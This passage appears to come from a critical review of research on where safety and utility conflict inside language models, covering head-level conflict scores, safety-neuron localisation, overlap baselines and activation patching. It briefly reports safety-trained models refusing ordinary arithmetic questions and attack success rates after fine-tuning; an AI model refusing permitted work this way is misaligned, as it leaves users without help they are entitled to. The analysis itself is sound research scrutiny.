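In all three models, training the lowest-conflict quarter of heads preserved more utility than training the highest-conflict quarter. The gap was 5 points in Llama, 18 in Qwen and 13 in Mistral. In Llama and Qwen, the lowest-conflict quarter also gave slightly better safety. In Mistral, its safety was 5 points lower, so some of its utility advantage may come from learning less about refusal.

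Training the lowest-conflict quarter of heads beat training a random quarter on both safety and utility only in Qwen. In Llama it scored 3.5 points higher on utility but 1.8 lower on safety, and in Mistral it scored 1.7 higher on utility but 0.9 lower on safety. Most of the improvement over training every head came from training fewer of them. In Llama, training a random quarter instead of all the heads raised utility by 21 points, and choosing the quarter by conflict score added another 3.5. This fits Xue and Mirzasoleiman's finding that a very restricted update can make a model safe with little loss of reasoning ability.

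Cai and colleagues also combined their selection with PCGrad, which removes the opposing part of a gradient. The utility gap between the highest- and lowest-conflict quarters shrank from 13 points to under 2 in Mistral and from 5 to 3 in Llama, but stayed at 18 in Qwen. The Mistral result suggests that opposed gradients did some of the damage in that model. But the correction used the same 500 MMLU questions as its reference for utility, and Mistral's MMLU score rose above that of the original model, so the extra data may have helped directly. Training all of Mistral's heads with PCGrad kept the most utility (38.6, against 36.5 for the lowest-conflict quarter), although safety was lower, so the paper is wrong to say that the combined method "consistently dominates the frontier across all models".

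### Lost ability or a lost habit

Some of the lost utility seems to come from a change in how the models answer. About nine-tenths of the 18-point gap in Qwen comes from the two mathematics tests. On GSM8K, Qwen scored 84% after training on the lowest-conflict quarter, but between 30% and 36% after training on any of the other three. Its MMLU scores stayed between 66% and 68% throughout.

The sample answers suggest that this happened because safety training taught the model to give short answers and refusals, and it then did the same on mathematics questions. After training on all the heads, a model asked to add up the frogs in two lakes replied "66" without any working, when the answer was 81. It gave the right number for a question about an internet bill, again without working, and refused to calculate a babysitter's pay for 50 minutes.

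Cai and colleagues got a similar result when they later repeated the experiment on the key and value matrices, which determine what a head can match and what information it passes on. Training the highest-conflict quarter left Llama with 11% on CSQA, below the 20% expected from guessing among the five options. Forgetting some facts should not make a model do worse than guessing, so Llama had probably stopped giving usable answers to many of the questions.

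If this reading is right, the high-scoring heads may help the model follow the format of a task. Freezing them would still be useful, but the result would provide little evidence about whether safety and mathematical reasoning compete for the same heads.

### Does the score predict the loss?

To test whether the conflict score predicts the trade-off between safety and utility, Cai and colleagues divided the utility that each group lost by the safety it gained. A ratio of 0.41, for example, means losing 0.41 points of utility for each point of safety gained. They then correlated this ratio with the group's average conflict score.

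| Group | Llama: score, cost | Qwen: score, cost | Mistral: score, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest conflict | 1.27, 0.41 | 1.22, 1.10 | 1.21, 0.81 |
| Second highest | 0.88, 0.37 | 0.91, 1.25 | 0.89, 0.37 |
| Second lowest | 0.67, 0.27 | 0.71, 1.01 | 0.68, 0.34 |
| Lowest conflict | 0.47, 0.19 | 0.53, 0.15 | 0.46, 0.19 |
| Correlation | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.95 |

Each of these correlations rests on only four points. If the scores and costs were unrelated and normally distributed, every correlation between −1 and 1 would be equally likely with four points, so a correlation of 0.73 or more would occur about one time in seven. Qwen's group with the second-highest scores also had the largest cost, and three of its four groups had about the same cost, so the result is closer to one low-cost group and three high-cost groups than to a steady trend.

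The evidence is stronger for MMLU alone. In all three models, the drops in MMLU performance followed the same order as the conflict scores, which would happen by chance about once in 14,000 tries. But the scores were also computed using MMLU questions, so this is the easiest test for CAST to pass.

Cai and colleagues also sorted the heads by O alone, which shows how strongly the gradients oppose each other. Since the cosine equals 1 − 2·O, the group averages convert back into approximate cosines:

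| Group, sorted by O alone | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most opposed quarter | −0.26 | −0.14 | −0.22 |
| Second | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Third | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Least opposed quarter | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.32 |

Even the most opposed quarter of Llama's heads has an average O of 0.63, although the paper describes its risky heads as ones where O approaches 1. An O of 0.63 corresponds to a cosine of −0.26, at which PCGrad would keep about 97% of a gradient's length. In half of the groups, the gradients agree slightly on average.

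This mild opposition was a poor predictor of where MMLU accuracy would fall. In Llama, O alone had a correlation of −0.13 with the loss in MMLU accuracy, and the least opposed quarter of heads lost as much accuracy per point of safety as the most opposed quarter. O alone correlated much better with the overall loss in utility, at 0.96 in Llama, slightly above the full score, 0.62 in Qwen and 0.77 in Mistral. The correlation for S alone also varied between models, from 0.99 in Llama to 0.46 in Qwen. Cai and colleagues infer that a reliable score needs both O and S.

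A developer who only wants a good set of heads to train might do almost as well with O alone. In Mistral, training the quarter of heads with the lowest O gave better utility and safety (33.1 and 68.0) than training the quarter with the lowest C (32.5 and 65.1). In Llama, one choice gave about one point more utility and the other about two points more safety. In Qwen, choosing by C was clearly better, with 5 points more safety and almost the same utility.

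The Mistral comparison needs some caution because the paper reports nearly identical results for the lowest-conflict quarter of heads and the quarter with the lowest S, which should contain different heads. Six of the seven benchmark scores for the lowest-conflict quarter also match, to two decimal places, those from an experiment with a different training method and different data. Independent runs are unlikely to produce such matches, so at least some of these rows were probably copied by mistake.

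### Changing the calibration questions

The strongest evidence against the score comes from tests in which Cai and colleagues replaced the 500 MMLU questions with 100 from either MMLU or GSM8K. They then recalculated the scores, regrouped the heads and trained each group again. The table shows the resulting utility.

| Group | Llama, MMLU questions | Llama, GSM8K questions | Qwen, MMLU questions | Qwen, GSM8K questions |
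|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest conflict | 55.6 | 59.4 | 73.9 | 73.1 |
| Second highest | 57.9 | 58.4 | 64.9 | 76.0 |
| Second lowest | 59.1 | 62.1 | 72.7 | 61.2 |
| Lowest conflict | 63.2 | 54.7 | 74.7 | 72.6 |

When the quarters were chosen with 100 MMLU questions instead of 500, the order held in Llama but not in Qwen, though the paper calls the diagnosis robust. Qwen's highest-conflict quarter kept 73.9 points of utility and reached 84.6 on safety, better on both measures than the lowest-conflict quarter in the main experiment. It scored 87% on GSM8K, compared with 36% for the highest-conflict quarter chosen with 500 questions.

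When the conflict scores were calibrated on GSM8K questions, the lowest-conflict quarter of heads was no longer the best to train in either model. In Llama it was the worst, and its GSM8K accuracy was 63%, compared with 83% for the second-lowest quarter. Calibrating the score on mathematics therefore did not identify the heads that were safest to train for mathematics.

Cai and colleagues blame the practice of switching off one head at a time. Mathematical reasoning takes many steps, and if other heads can compensate for the missing one, accuracy barely changes. An important head then gets a low utility rank and is placed in the lowest-conflict group, where training damages it. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found evidence of such compensation between layers: when one layer of attention heads is switched off, a later layer appears to take over its function. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language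 Models* (2024) found that models also compensate for the loss of many single heads, although incompletely.

Bair and colleagues' results suggest that compensation is only a partial explanation. They too switched off Llama's heads one at a time and tested each version on 100 GSM8K questions. Removing the five heads that mattered most cut accuracy by 48 points, so single ablations can find some of the heads that are important for mathematics. Two heads accounted for most of the drop, and different search methods often picked different heads beyond those two.

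That instability suggests noise as a simpler explanation. With 100 questions, one changed answer moves accuracy by one percentage point. Most of the 1,024 heads probably change only a few answers, so many will tie and chance will decide much of their order. A few critical heads would still stand out, but CAST needs a reliable ranking of all the heads. Noise would also explain why Qwen's order broke down with 100 MMLU questions, which don't involve long chains of reasoning. Using more questions would reduce the noise, but the reported timings imply that even 100 examples take about 19 hours for Llama on one high-end processor.

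Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their calibration questions may miss the patterns of specialised fields such as programming, and that CAST scores the heads only once, before training, although the conflict may move to other heads during training. The preprint of *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* listed a third limit, that the experiments covered only query matrices. The published version adds the key and value matrices. It mentions only preliminary results for the feed-forward layers, which hold most of a model's parameters, and gives no figures for them.

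### Does conflict sit in a few heads?

If a small group of high-conflict heads caused most of the damage, training all the others should be fairly harmless. Cai and colleagues tested this in Llama by training larger and larger shares of the heads, starting from either end of the ranking. These are the utility scores:

| Share of heads trained | Lowest scores first | Highest scores first |
|---|---|---|
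| 25% | 61.3 | 56.0 |
| 50% | 57.9 | 54.8 |
| 75% | 56.0 | 57.8 |
| 100% | 36.8 | 36.8 |

Training only the 75% of heads with the lowest conflict scores leaves out the heads that supposedly cause the damage. Yet utility was 56.0, slightly lower than the 57.8 measured when the *least* conflicted quarter was left out instead. In both cases, training the remaining quarter as well lowered utility by about 20 points. The damage in this test depended mostly on how many heads were changed, which the paper's account of a few dangerous heads cannot explain.

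The paper's maps of the scores show scattered hot spots, mostly in layers 10 to 25, but they cannot show whether a few heads account for most of the utility at risk. This is because S comes from ranks, which are evenly spaced however unequal the underlying effects are. Bair and colleagues' experiments are better evidence of concentration, because removing five heads out of 1,024 cut Llama's GSM8K accuracy by about 40 points and its general scores by only 1. But those experiments located the heads that an ability depends on, and did not involve safety training. CAST's highest-conflict group contains 256 heads, which is too many to call "a few".

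The location of the hot spots also seems at odds with Xue and Mirzasoleiman's results. They trained different sets of 16 layers in a 48-layer Qwen model and got the best balance of safety and reasoning from the middle set, layers 17 to 32. Cai and colleagues find the most conflict at roughly the same relative depth. Both results may be right, because Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained feed-forward weights while Cai and colleagues trained query matrices. But a developer could not conclude from CAST's maps that safety training should avoid the middle of a network.

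In principle, conflict can concentrate in one head. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small attention model with three heads on two tasks that conflict over one input feature. The first task requires the model to ignore the feature, and the second requires it to give the feature a weight of a. Joint training settles on a weight of a/2, which leaves each task with an error of a²/4. When training starts from small random weights, almost all of this compromise ends up in a single head. In four of nine cases, that head does nothing else important, and removing it cuts the error on the first task to zero and quadruples the error on the second. The model is far simpler than a language model, and its features are fixed in advance, but the result shows that ordinary training can produce the kind of local conflict that CAST is meant to detect.

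Low-conflict updates can also do harm. In Llama, updating even the lowest-conflict quarter of heads lowered utility by almost 5 points. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports a similar result for the reverse problem, where ordinary fine-tuning damages safety. Fine-tuning on 100 examples chosen for low gradient conflict did less damage than fine-tuning on 100 random examples, but attacks on the model still succeeded more than half of the time.

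The strongest evidence for CAST is that training the lowest-scoring quarter of heads kept more utility than training the highest-scoring quarter. This held in every model of the main experiment and in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model (71.7 against 68.6, with almost equal safety). The choice of heads to train does seem to affect the trade-off between safety and utility. The stronger claim, that the conflict is concentrated in a few heads, would need an experiment that freezes only those heads, trains the rest, and keeps most of the utility. In the closest test so far, on Llama, freezing the highest-conflict quarter of heads worked no better than freezing the lowest-conflict quarter.

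## Overlap between the weights important for safety and for utility

CAST scores whole attention heads, and a single head in Llama-3.1-8B has more than half a million query weights. Other researchers work with individual weights or neurons and ask whether the model relies on the same ones for safety and for utility. They give each weight or neuron an *importance score*, which estimates how much a behaviour depends on it, and compute the scores once on safety data and once on utility data. The top few per cent for safety form the *safety region*, and the top few per cent for utility form the *utility region*. The researchers then compare the two regions.

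### Three importance scores

*Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses two scores that other researchers devised for shrinking networks. Its safety data pairs harmful requests with refusals, and its utility data pairs ordinary instructions with answers.

The first score, SNIP, estimates how much the loss would change if a weight were zero. For a weight W and a loss L on one example, it is

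SNIP = |W · ∂L/∂W|

averaged over all the examples. The gradient entry ∂L/∂W is the slope of the loss, and W is the distance from the weight's current value to zero. A weight of 0.5 with a slope of 0.02 therefore scores 0.01. The absolute value discards the sign, so a weight that harms a behaviour can score as high as one that supports it. If a weight has a high score on both datasets, SNIP does not show whether the two objectives pull it the same way or in opposite ways.

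The second score, Wanda, ignores the loss and estimates how much a weight contributes to the output of its own layer:

Wanda = |W| · ‖X‖

Here ‖X‖ is the overall size of the weight's input while the model processes the responses in the dataset. Wei and colleagues ranked the weights within each row of a matrix and kept the top few per cent of every row.

The table applies Wanda to an invented row of five weights and keeps the top two for each objective.

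| Weight | Size of weight | Signal, safety data | Signal, utility data | Safety score | Utility score | In top two for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 3 | 3 | 6.0 | 6.0 | both |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1 | 5 | 1.0 | 5.0 | utility |
| 3 | 0.5 | 8 | 1 | 4.0 | 0.5 | safety |
| 4 | 0.4 | 2 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | neither |
| 5 | 0.1 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | neither |

Weight 1 is in both sets mainly because it is large. A weight's size doesn't depend on the dataset, so Wanda tends to pick some of the same weights for any two behaviours, even unrelated ones. SNIP shares this tendency because it also multiplies by the weight, though the gradient gives the data more influence.

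Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, scored larger units. Their "neuron" is a whole row or column of a weight matrix. For a harmful question x, a neuron's importance is

‖h′(x) − h(x)‖

where h(x) is the layer's output and h′(x) is the output with that neuron switched off. A neuron counts as a safety neuron if its importance passes a threshold for *every* harmful question in the dataset.

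This definition uses no benign questions. A neuron needed to process any English sentence would pass the test, since harmful questions are English sentences too. The score also measures how much the layer's output changes, whether or not that change affects refusal.

### The case for separable units

A unit in a model can be important for safety only, for utility only, for both, or for neither. If some units matter only for safety, developers could train them without harming utility, or protect them while training the model for other purposes. Units that matter for neither might be even more useful, because safety training could use them as spare capacity.

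Wei and colleagues took the top-scoring safety weights in Llama 2 chat models and discarded those that also scored high on utility, which left about 3% of the models' weights. The safety neurons that Zhao and colleagues identified make up less than 1% of all parameters. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, 77% of these neurons were in the attention half of the layers. In both studies, ablating the identified units affected refusals much more than general test scores.

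The sizes of these regions depend partly on the cut-offs researchers choose. A top-1% rule selects 1% of the weights whether a behaviour depends on ten weights or on half the network. Wei and colleagues tried cut-offs from 0.1% to 90% for each objective, so their 3% is the size of a region that worked well in their tests.

Training experiments test separability more directly. Zhao and colleagues trained only the safety neurons for one pass over 50 examples of refusals. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average success rate of four kinds of attack fell from 65.5% to 2.0%. Accuracy rose from 65.2% to 67.3% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and from 63.2% to 69.6% on GSM8K, a school-mathematics test.

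The result shows that a small update can be enough to improve safety, but the main comparison was with a different training method and did not include an equally small set of random neurons. That control matters because Cai and colleagues got most of their benefit from training fewer heads and only a little from choosing them well.

When Zhao and colleagues trained the safety neurons of a Llama 2 base model for longer, with ten passes, its harmful score fell to zero, but its score on general tests also fell from about 30 to zero. The training changed fewer than 1% of the parameters. This shows that these neurons aren't isolated from the rest of the network, even if the model can tolerate a light adjustment to them.

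Zhao and colleagues also looked for overlap between the safety neurons and "foundation neurons", identified by applying the same method to Wikipedia text. They suspected that ordinary fine-tuning damages safety because it changes neurons in both sets. To test this, they gave two models extra safety training, either on all the safety neurons or only on those outside the foundation set, and then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded afterwards.

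| Extra safety training | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 79 |
| All safety neurons | 38 | 72 |
| Only safety neurons outside the foundation set | 26 | 41 |

Mathematics scores differed by less than two points across the three versions of each model. Avoiding the shared neurons clearly helped, which is good evidence that distinguishing shared from separate neurons is useful in practice. However, Llama had complied with none of these requests before the mathematics training, so much of the damage remained. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of safety neurons outside the foundation set. If they are right, the overlap is substantial, though they do not report its size.

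### How much overlap chance would produce

A count of shared units means little without a chance baseline. Suppose a researcher picks two random sets, of sizes a and b, from N units. Each unit in the first set has a probability of b/N of also being in the second, so the expected number of shared units is

a · b / N

In the five-weight example, two pairs of weights chosen at random would share 2 × 2 / 5 = 0.8 weights on average, so finding one shared weight is no evidence of a link between safety and utility.

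The overlap expected by chance depends on the cut-off. Two random sets that each contain 1% of the weights share about 1% of their members, while sets that each contain 20% share about 20%. Small sets therefore barely overlap even when they are chosen at random. If 95% of the top safety weights lie outside the top 5% of utility weights, the overlap is no lower than chance, so it is not evidence that the two objectives depend on different weights.

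The baseline can also be very small in a large model. In *NeuronTune*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) searched for safety and utility neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, using the usual definition of a neuron as one unit in a feed-forward layer. To score a neuron for safety, they recorded its activity on a harmful question, first alone and then with a misleading prompt added. They then gradually changed the activity from the first value to the second and added up the effect on the probability of a safe reply. For utility, they measured how strongly each neuron's activity affects the probability of a good answer to a benign question.

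Pan and colleagues mapped 2,000 safety neurons and 2,000 utility neurons. As a hypothetical example, suppose two sets of this size shared 100 neurons, or 5% of each set. Their overlap (IoU), the number of shared neurons divided by the number in at least one set, would be 100/3,900, or about 0.03. With those figures, safety and utility would look almost separate.

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 14,336 feed-forward neurons each, or 458,752 in total. Two random sets of 2,000 would therefore share about 2,000 × 2,000 / 458,752 ≈ 9 neurons on average, give or take about 3. The supposed overlap of 100 would be a small share of each set, but at more than 11 times the random baseline, it would be far too large to be due to chance. Smaller sets have a lower baseline, and two random sets of 500 would share about half a neuron on average.

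Part of such an excess could arise if both kinds of neuron gathered in the same layers. The published counts for sets of 2,000 neurons show how large this effect could be. No layer contains more than 205 of the safety neurons, so a neuron picked at random from any one layer has at most a 205/14,336 chance, about 1.4%, of being a safety neuron. Even if every utility neuron were in the layer with the most safety neurons, chance would produce only about 29 shared neurons. Safety neurons peak in layer 13 and utility neurons in layer 31, so the number expected by chance is probably much lower.

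A harder explanation to rule out is that some neurons strongly affect almost everything the model writes. These neurons would score high for translation or poetry as well as for safety and utility. A fairer baseline would be the overlap between two unrelated abilities. If those also shared about 100 neurons, the result would show only that Llama has some very influential neurons.

Pan and colleagues changed the model's behaviour by learning a multiplier for the activity of each neuron they had identified. The multipliers started above 1 for safety neurons and below 1 for utility neurons. Llama's refusal rate rose from 11% to 50% for harmful questions with misleading prompts, but only from 2% to 3% for benign questions. Its MMLU accuracy fell from 64.4% to 60.9%.

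Adjusting more safety neurons produced a clearer trade-off. With the number of utility neurons fixed at 500, raising the number of safety neurons from 500 to 2,000 increased refusals of harmful questions from 41% to 84%. Refusals of benign questions also rose, from 1% to 7%, and the generated text became much less varied. Pan and colleagues suggest that some neurons store knowledge relevant to both objectives. But changing the activity of 2,000 neurons may disturb a model's writing whatever those neurons do, so this experiment cannot establish that shared neurons caused the trade-off.

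### Do different safety datasets find the same region?

Comparing a safety region with a utility region assumes that the safety region is reasonably stable. Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* They argue that if a safety region is a real property of the model, different sets of harmful questions should lead to the same region.

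They examined four locating methods. They tested Wei and colleagues' approach separately with SNIP and Wanda, and also tested Zhao and colleagues' neuron method, which they call SafeNeuron. NLSR trains a LoRA correction that improves safety, reduces its rank, and then takes the largest 20% of its entries. SafeLayer looks for a block of neighbouring layers.

For each of the first three methods, Li and colleagues used the original dataset and nine new samples of the same size from a public collection of harmful questions. Each dataset had 128 examples for SNIP and Wanda, 200 for SafeNeuron and 2,000 for NLSR. The researchers located a safety region with each of the ten datasets and computed the regions' IoU, which is the number of units found in all ten divided by the number found in at least one. They then located a utility region with the same method, removed its units from all ten safety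 regions, and computed the IoU again.

| Method | Model | IoU of ten safety regions | IoU after removing utility units |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP, top 1% | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Wanda, top 1% | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| SafeNeuron | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.62 | 0.16 |
| SafeNeuron | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.58 | 0.19 |
| SafeNeuron | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| SafeNeuron | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.48 | 0.14 |
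| NLSR | Llama-3-8B | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| NLSR | Mistral-7B | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| NLSR | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.45 | 0.09 |

The utility region used for SNIP and Wanda in this table is also the top 1%. Across all models and cut-offs, the first IoU ranged from 0.28 to 0.72, except for NLSR on Mistral, where it was 0.01. Wanda's values were consistently higher than SNIP's, as expected, because Wanda's score depends heavily on weight size.

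Another problem with NLSR is that many different pairs of LoRA matrices B and A give the same product, so two training runs could make the same change to the model and still differ in the largest entries of B and A. This may explain some of NLSR's instability, but not why Mistral did so much worse than the other two models.

SafeLayer has two stages, and Li and colleagues could reproduce only the first. That stage measures how similar the model's internal activity is for two benign questions, and how similar it is for a benign and a harmful question. The two kinds of pair are equally similar in the early layers but differ in the middle layers, so by then the model has begun to distinguish harmful questions from benign ones. Li and colleagues found this pattern in all four models they tested and with all ten sets of harmful questions.

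The second stage is meant to find exactly where the safety layers end. It involves scaling the weights of a growing block of layers up or down and counting how many of 731 harmless but alarming-sounding questions, such as how to kill a Python process, the model refuses. The original code for counting refusals was not available, so Li and colleagues tried keyword matching and a GPT-4 judge. Neither reproduced the published count for the unmodified Llama 2 model. The GPT-4 judge agreed closely with a human rater, so judging errors are unlikely to fully explain the mismatch.

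The block's supposed end also moved with new sets of questions. Refusals peaked when the block ended at layer 16, 20, 24 or 29 in Llama 2, and at layer 13, 16 or 28 in Llama 3. These results undermine the idea of one well-defined block of safety layers, but they do not contradict the first stage's finding that the model begins to distinguish harmful from benign questions in its middle layers.

### Ten-way overlap is a strict standard

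Li and colleagues describe most of these IoU values as low to moderate and say that a perfect method would score 1. But a unit counts as shared only if all ten datasets select it, and it adds to the denominator if even one does.

Suppose each of ten regions contains 100 weights, of which 80 are the same in all ten and the other 20 occur in that region alone. The regions contain 80 + 10 × 20 = 280 different weights, so the IoU is 80/280, or 0.29. This equals SNIP's score for Llama-2-7B-Chat, even though any two of these regions share 80% of their weights. The same IoU could also come from a smaller common core, as low as 29% of each region, if the other weights recur in several regions.

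All of these values are also far above chance. Ten random sets that each contain 1% of the weights would have an expected IoU of about 10⁻¹⁹. For sets of 20%, as in NLSR, the expected IoU is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, so even Mistral's 0.01 is tens of thousands of times higher. Overlap above chance is unsurprising, though, because the ten datasets all contain harmful questions in English and the scores partly reflect fixed properties of the weights.

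Much of the disagreement involved a single dataset. For SafeNeuron in Llama 3, Li and colleagues added the datasets one at a time and tracked the IoU after removing utility neurons. Adding one of the nine new samples last lowered the IoU by only 3.3%, while adding the original dataset last lowered it by 23.7%. The nine samples come from one source and have nearly identical average meanings, while the original differs slightly. The test therefore mixes sampling noise among similar datasets with a real shift when the questions come from a different source.

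To study that shift, Li and colleagues built datasets that each covered one kind of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime. With SNIP and Wanda, datasets with more similar meanings tended to give more similar regions, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.77. With SafeNeuron, the correlations were only 0.12 to 0.28. The SNIP and Wanda results come from only ten pairs of datasets, covering five kinds of harm, and several of the SNIP correlations were not statistically significant.

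### The stable part is mostly shared with utility

The fall in IoU after removing utility units is more informative than the IoU itself, because it lets us calculate a minimum for the overlap between safety and utility. Li and colleagues do not report that overlap directly.

For SafeNeuron in Llama-2-7B-Chat, at least 88% of the neurons that all ten safety datasets selected also belong to the utility region. This follows from the drop in the IoU of the ten safety regions from 0.62 to 0.16 when utility neurons are removed. If 100 neurons occur in at least one safety region, an IoU of 0.62 means that 62 of them occur in all ten. If all the removed neurons came from those 62, about 55 would have to be removed to lower the IoU to 0.16, because (62 − 55)/(100 − 55) ≈ 0.16. Removing any of the other 38 would raise the IoU, so even more of the 62 would have to be removed to reach 0.16.

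The same calculation gives these minimum shares for several rows of the earlier table. The last column shows the share that chance would produce.

| Method and model | Minimum share of the common core that is also in the utility region | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| SNIP, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 39% | 1% |
| Wanda, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 66% | 1% |
| SafeNeuron, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 88% | at most 24% |
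| NLSR, Llama-3-8B | 86% | 20% |

The chance figure for SafeNeuron is a maximum because the method selects at most 1,000 of the 4,096 neurons in an attention matrix for each question and keeps only those selected for every question.

A different score could give a very different overlap. Pan and colleagues measured how a neuron's response to a misleading prompt affects the chance of a safe reply, which should exclude much of the ordinary processing involved in reading and writing. SafeNeuron includes any neuron that always matters when the question is harmful, and most of these apparently always matter when it is benign too. A figure for the percentage of neurons that safety and utility share is therefore incomplete without the score and the cut-off.

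### No safety region, or methods too weak to find it

Li and colleagues leave open whether a stable safety region exists. Perhaps it doesn't, because the model handles different harmful questions with different parts of the network. Wei and colleagues point out that refusing a request for help with fraud requires understanding the steps involved, recognising the harm and writing a suitable reply. Only some of that work is specific to safety. On this view, the units common to all harmful questions are mostly those used to understand language, which would explain why so many of them are also utility units.

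Zhao and colleagues' comparison of five languages is consistent with this. Typically, fewer than 30% of the safety neurons for one language were also safety neurons for another. The result is ambiguous, however, because a neuron that is active for every harmful question in Thai may just be helping the model to read Thai.

The other possibility is that a safety region exists but the methods are too crude to find it. SNIP and Wanda rank billions of weights using 128 examples, and a weight just above the cut-off in one sample can easily fall below it in the next. This noise may partly explain the low IoU after removing utility units. The weights with the highest safety scores are often large ones that also score high on utility, so removing the utility region takes out the weights that most reliably qualify for the safety region. The remaining weights are closer to the cut-off, where chance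 most affects which ones qualify.

The IoU for SNIP rose from 0.29 to 0.42 as the cut-off widened from 1% to 9%, so the apparent stability depends considerably on the cut-off. Larger datasets would help to show whether noise is the problem or the model really uses different units for different questions. If noise is the problem, overlap should increase with the number of examples, but if the model uses different units, overlap should level off well below 1. Li and colleagues' experiments don't include this test. Repeating the procedure with ten mathematics datasets would also help, since a similar fall there would suggest that the method is at fault, or at least that the fall is not specific to safety.

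Freezing experiments have given mixed results. Li and colleagues cite two studies, one by Zhao and colleagues, as evidence that protecting the located units during fine-tuning can preserve safety. Wei and colleagues found that freezing the region they had identified protected the model only against small changes, and suggest that further training may create new routes around it. Li and colleagues similarly suggest that other neurons may take over the frozen region's function. If so, a method could correctly identify the units a model uses for safety now but not the ones it will use after more training.

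## Neurons that two objectives use in opposite ways

Two objectives can rely on the same neuron without conflicting. A neuron that responds to questions, for example, might help a model both refuse harmful questions and answer harmless ones. The objectives conflict only if, on the same text, safety works best when the neuron is highly active and helpfulness works best when it is nearly inactive. The neuron has only one level of activity at each point in a text, so that level must be worse than ideal for one objective or both.

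Overlap between two sets of important neurons cannot show whether two objectives use a neuron in opposite ways, because importance scores don't measure the level of activity each objective needs. Recording the neuron's activity in a safety-trained model and a helpfulness-trained one would show any difference, but many differences don't affect the model's output. To find the ones that do, researchers have to change the activity. In *activation patching*, they replace a neuron's activity in one model with activity recorded from another model, or from another run of the same model, and check whether the output changes.

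Two groups have looked for opposed demands in this way, and both compare safety with helpfulness to users.

### The neurons that safety training changes most

In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models of about 7 billion parameters on ordinary conversations. They then made each model safer with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of replies and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. Both stages learned only multipliers for the activity of the feed-forward neurons and left the original weights unchanged. Each neuron therefore kept its role in the network, so it is reasonable to swap its activity between versions of the same model.

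To find the neurons that safety training had changed most, they ran the models from before and after DPO on the same prompts and replies. A neuron's change score is the root mean square of the difference in its activity:

change score = √(average of (activity after − activity before)²)

Suppose a neuron's activity on three fragments of a reply is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1 before safety training and 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1 afterwards. The differences are 0.1, −0.2 and 0, and the score is their root mean square, √(0.05/3), or about 0.13. Squaring removes the signs, so a neuron that safety training makes more active and helpfulness training makes less active can score high for both.

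Chen and colleagues took the 20,000 highest-scoring neurons in each model as its safety neurons. These make up 5.7% of the feed-forward neurons in Llama, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma. Repeating the training with five random seeds gave almost the same set each time. The neurons' function is less clear. Among the top neurons in Llama, one promotes words related to food, another promotes conjunctions and a third promotes closing brackets.

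### Restoring safety by patching

Patching usually tests a model's next fragment of text, but a harmful reply takes many fragments. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the patch throughout the reply:

1. Run the safety-trained model on the text so far and record the activity of the chosen neurons.
2. Run the model from before safety training on the same text, with those neurons set to the recorded values.
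3. Add the patched model's next fragment to the text and start again.

A separate scoring model rated how harmful the replies were on four benchmarks. The table shows how much of the improvement from safety training the patch restored, based on the average harm scores. A value above 100% means the patched model scored as safer than the safety-trained one.

| Model | Beavertails | RedTeam | HarmBench | JailbreakLLMs |
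|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 102% | 104% | 81% | 80% |
| Mistral | 97% | 87% | 82% | 74% |
| Gemma | 81% | 67% | 71% | 77% |

The paper's headline claim is that patching these neurons restores over 90% of safety performance. That figure seems to compare final scores on Beavertails rather than improvements. Gemma scored −8.2 before safety training, −13.6 after it, and −12.6 with the patch (lower is safer). The patched score is 93% of the safety-trained score, but the patch restored only 81% of the improvement.

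Restoring 67% or more of the gain with 3 to 6% of the neurons is still a large effect. Patching random neurons from the same layers had no effect, but this control is fairly weak. Safety training barely changed most neurons (only 876 in Llama had a change score above 0.1), so patching random ones mostly replaces their activity with nearly the same values. The comparison therefore shows that the changes in activity matter, but not that the chosen neurons were specialised for safety.

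The result also depends on how researchers choose the neurons. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) patched only neurons associated with toxic language and reproduced 2.5% to 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity. The rest came from shifts spread across all the feed-forward neurons.

### Swapping activity between a safe model and a helpful one

Chen and colleagues then applied the same method to seven preference datasets: two for safety, two for helpfulness, two for reasoning and one for extracting information from text. They ranked the neurons by change score after training on each dataset and compared the rankings. In Llama and Mistral, the safety and helpfulness rankings were strongly correlated, while the rankings for reasoning and information extraction correlated with them much less. Gemma's results were irregular for one of the safety datasets, which Chen and colleagues attribute to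 its small size.

About 15,000 neurons were important for both safety and helpfulness. If each objective had 20,000 important neurons, the two sets share three-quarters of their members, which gives an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.6. Two random sets of that size in Llama would share only about 1,100 neurons.

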